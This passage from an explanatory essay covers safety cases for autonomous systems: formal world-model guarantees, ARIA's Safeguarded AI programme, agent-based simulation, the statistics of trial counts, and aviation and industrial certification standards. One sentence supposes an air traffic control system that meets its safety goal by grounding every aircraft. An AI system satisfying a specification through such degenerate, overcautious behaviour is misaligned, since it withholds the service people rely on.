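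Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must have an accurate model of the world, which suggests such models are possible. Third, every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit.

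The third reply is right, and it is also the best reason to build a safety case. The second is weaker because an attacker needs only one working plan and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to anticipate everything that might go wrong. The strength of the first depends on how often the model is wrong and how many steps the proof covers. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and a corridor crossing takes 200 steps, that lower bound is about 98% for one crossing and 82% for ten. Someone also has to justify the value of ε through observation.

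In a reply that accompanies Dickson's essay, a reader rightly points out that nobody has to simulate a human body to check that a synthesiser refuses to make the sequences on a list. Such a machine would be valuable, but its guarantee avoids the modelling problem by covering only the listed sequences, so the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

Where people cannot write a world model by hand, a machine could learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic version of their learned model as they go, with a measured error between the two, and that a verifier work on the symbolic version. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in sensing, memory or planning can still lead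 to unsafe decisions. High average accuracy can also hide errors in the cases that matter. A learned model of the corridor could be right 99.9% of the time but wrong whenever two robots arrive together, if that rarely happened in its training data.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work of this kind since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to develop specialised AI for producing guarantees. ARIA dropped this part because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the same abilities (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme has also given up on quick international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", according to its revised plan (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026). Its initial focus is now cybersecurity, where the world to be modelled consists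 largely of other software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. In the corridor table, these are the rows without proofs.

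### What a simulated society can show

Simulation can help with those rows, especially when the system contains many agents whose joint behaviour nobody can calculate. In an agent-based simulation, the modeller gives each agent rules, runs the agents together and observes the overall pattern. As with any test, a thousand runs without a collision do not prove that the modelled robots never collide, though a single collision would disprove it.

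Social scientists also use these simulations to explain existing patterns. Joshua Epstein holds that an explanation must show how realistic agents could produce the pattern within a realistic time. But in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2023) stresses that producing a pattern is not enough to explain it, because a simulation can produce the right pattern from absurd rules, and several different sets of rules can produce the same pattern.

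Suppose a larger fleet uses the corridor, and the operator's records show robots crossing in bursts, about five eastbound and then about five westbound. One simulation reproduces this with the rule "follow the robot in front if it is going your way". Another uses a timer that changes the direction every minute. Both match the records, but if eastbound traffic doubled, the first rule could let an unbroken stream of eastbound robots keep the westbound ones waiting forever, while with the timer, robots in both directions would still get a turn.

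More records of the same bursts would not show which rule is correct. Epstein recommends collecting data about individual agents or designing experiments for which the rival rules predict different results. The operator could record when and why each robot enters the corridor, or send a long eastbound queue through it on a quiet day. Tuning the simulation on some weeks of data and testing its predictions on others also helps, although both rules might pass if traffic was normal throughout.

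Epstein does not regard several candidate rules as a failure, and proposes using evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate programs, to search for many sets of rules that produce the same pattern. A safety engineer could then accept a change to the warehouse only if it is safe under every set of rules found to fit the data, although the search could still miss the true one.

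Simulations of people need particular care. Perez (2006) warns in *Agents, idols, and icons* that models of human societies contain their designers' own ideas about how people think. If a modeller assumes that workers always keep clear of the robots, the simulation will show no injuries, but that result would reflect the assumption more than the behaviour of real workers.

### Running the same program in simulation and deployment

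Developers of software agents often rewrite a BDI program in a simpler form to run it in a simulator. This introduces an avoidable source of error, because they then deploy a different program from the one they tested. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) connected the BDI framework JaKtA to the simulator Alchemist so that the same agent code runs in both simulation and deployment. The code must get the time, random numbers, sensor readings and messages through a common interface, which either the simulator or the real platform implements.

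Their test had 16 simulated drones form a circle around a moving leader. The researchers varied only how finely the simulator divided the agents' reasoning cycles:

| What happens in one indivisible step | Result with one cycle per second and no variation in timing |
|---|---|
| Every agent completes a full cycle | The circle holds |
| One agent completes a full cycle | The circle holds |
| One agent senses, deliberates or acts | The drones lose the circle |

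The coarser simulations missed a fault that arises because real drones work independently, so a drone's information can be out of date by the time it acts. In the finest simulation, which included this delay, the drones kept their formation only when they ran two cycles per second. The corridor model had the same problem when it treated looking and entering as one step. When the researchers also let the agents' timing drift apart, errors appeared even at the middle setting.

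Baiardi and colleagues then ran the unchanged agent code outside the simulator, and again the drones failed to settle into formation. In this test, which they call a real-world deployment, one desktop computer ran each agent as a separate thread, and software stood in for the drones' movement and radio. This shows that the code is portable, but it does not test whether the simulation predicts how drones fly. The two runs may also have failed for different reasons. Faster cycles reduced the error in simulation, but the error remained on the desktop even though it ran the agents as fast as its processor allowed.

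The researchers deliberately wrote agents that depended on close synchronisation, so the experiment does not show how common such faults are. It does give a reason to check, for any simulation used in a safety case, which events it treated as simultaneous or indivisible and whether they would be so in the real system.

### How many trials are enough

Physical trials avoid errors in the simulator, but rare failures take a long time to rule out. In the earlier example of a neural network, 3,000 independent trials without a failure ruled out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the number of trials n for any small failure rate p:

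(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. The table applies the rule to a corridor with 500 crossings a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free crossings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 16 years |

If one crossing fails during the trials, the total required rises to about 4.7/p. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car which drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would pass the test 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive 3 million miles without intervention.

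Fulton and colleagues consider certification by statistics alone intractable, partly because even a slight change to the system should restart the count of test miles. They cite the fatal accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX and an Uber test car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original. They feared that fully autonomous vehicles might never reach the road if certification relied on statistics alone. That was too pessimistic about deployment, since driverless taxis now carry passengers, but it is still unclear which earlier miles count after each software update.

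Splitting the safety case into parts keeps some of the evidence valid when the system changes. Trials of the BDI robots' exit sensor remain valid after a programmer edits the plans, if the sensor and its use stay the same, and AJPF can check the edited plans in hours. The neural robots' trials tested the camera and the network together, so retraining the network undermines all of them.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easily violated. Suppose the network fails only in certain lighting, which changes from day to day but not within a day. A month with 100 crossings a day then provides 30 independent trials, not 3,000. The engineer can rule out bad lighting that occurs on about one day in ten or more, but not bad lighting that is rarer. Adding more robots with the same network does not help if they all work under the same lighting.

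Adaptive agents cause a deeper problem, because the trials change what the engineer is trying to measure. If robot 2 learns over a thousand crossings that robot 1 always brakes, it may stop waiting for its turn. Data from the early crossings would then make the pair look safer than it now is. People adapt as well. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe miles may stop being good evidence if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them. An engineer can freeze the robots' learning during and after the trials, but cannot stop drivers from adapting. For drivers, the best available evidence comes from continued monitoring, with a limit agreed in advance at which the robots must stop.

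### How certification treats programs and networks

Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with the rules for its use. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) find that current approaches often assume a fixed, finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a corridor gate, but a robot that meets unfamiliar situations or keeps learning may create hazards that nobody listed.

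One proposal divides an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit regulations, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer handles situations in which following a rule would be worse than breaking it. For example, a failing drone should leave its permitted zone and come down on empty land if it would otherwise crash into a crowd.

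This framework suits BDI agents because a reviewer can inspect why an agent acted as well as what it did. A car that speeds because it has stored the wrong speed limit needs a different fix from one that speeds to avoid a crash. A single network that turns images into steering commands has no separate layers to inspect.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that certifiers base their requirements on the licences people need for the same job, though the tests can't simply be reused. A written exam works for pilots partly because their memory is limited, so they have to understand the material, whereas software could store every answer without being able to apply any. Examiners also assume that people have common sense and an instinct for self-preservation, which software may lack. Regulators also have to specify how much work the system must do, because an air traffic control system could otherwise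 prevent collisions by grounding every aircraft.

Standards for machine learning put more emphasis on how developers build and test a network. The main one in aviation is ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. A joint committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE has worked on AI standards since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), which invited comments on a draft in August 2025, describes ED-324 as a process standard. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE from the same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gives June 2026 as the target publication date.

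The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing regulations, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Its first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that this proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI are to be covered later.

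The first proposal could therefore cover an aircraft's image classifier, but a controller that learned by trial and error would have to wait for a later one. A BDI agent would probably have to wait too, because it is a knowledge-based system, even though its decisions are easier to verify. Certifiers could still treat the agent's code as ordinary software.

Outside aviation, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews the situation for the particle physics laboratory, which is considering neural networks to control equipment such as cooling towers.

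| Field | Document | Position on neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft process standard in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 |
| European aviation | EASA's AI rules | First proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Addresses machine learning in safety-critical uses |
| Several industries | ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 | Address machine learning in safety-critical uses |
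| Chemical plants and other process industries | IEC 61511 | Did not consider neural networks for safety functions as of 2025 |

Fink and colleagues report that the road vehicle and cross-industry documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They describe a workflow in which a safety engineer first identifies what must not happen, such as a temperature above 60°C. A control engineer turns this into a precise requirement, and a specialist in formal methods translates it for a verification tool. The three usually have to repeat this several times, because their fields use different terms and the tools often support only the kind of requirement used in one field.

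A plant can still use neural networks despite the gap in IEC 61511. A network could adjust the fans to save energy while a conventional safety system shuts the plant down before it reaches 60°C. The safety case for overheating would then depend on the thermometer and the shutdown system, and the operator could retrain the network without repeating the trials of either, as long as the network cannot disable them.
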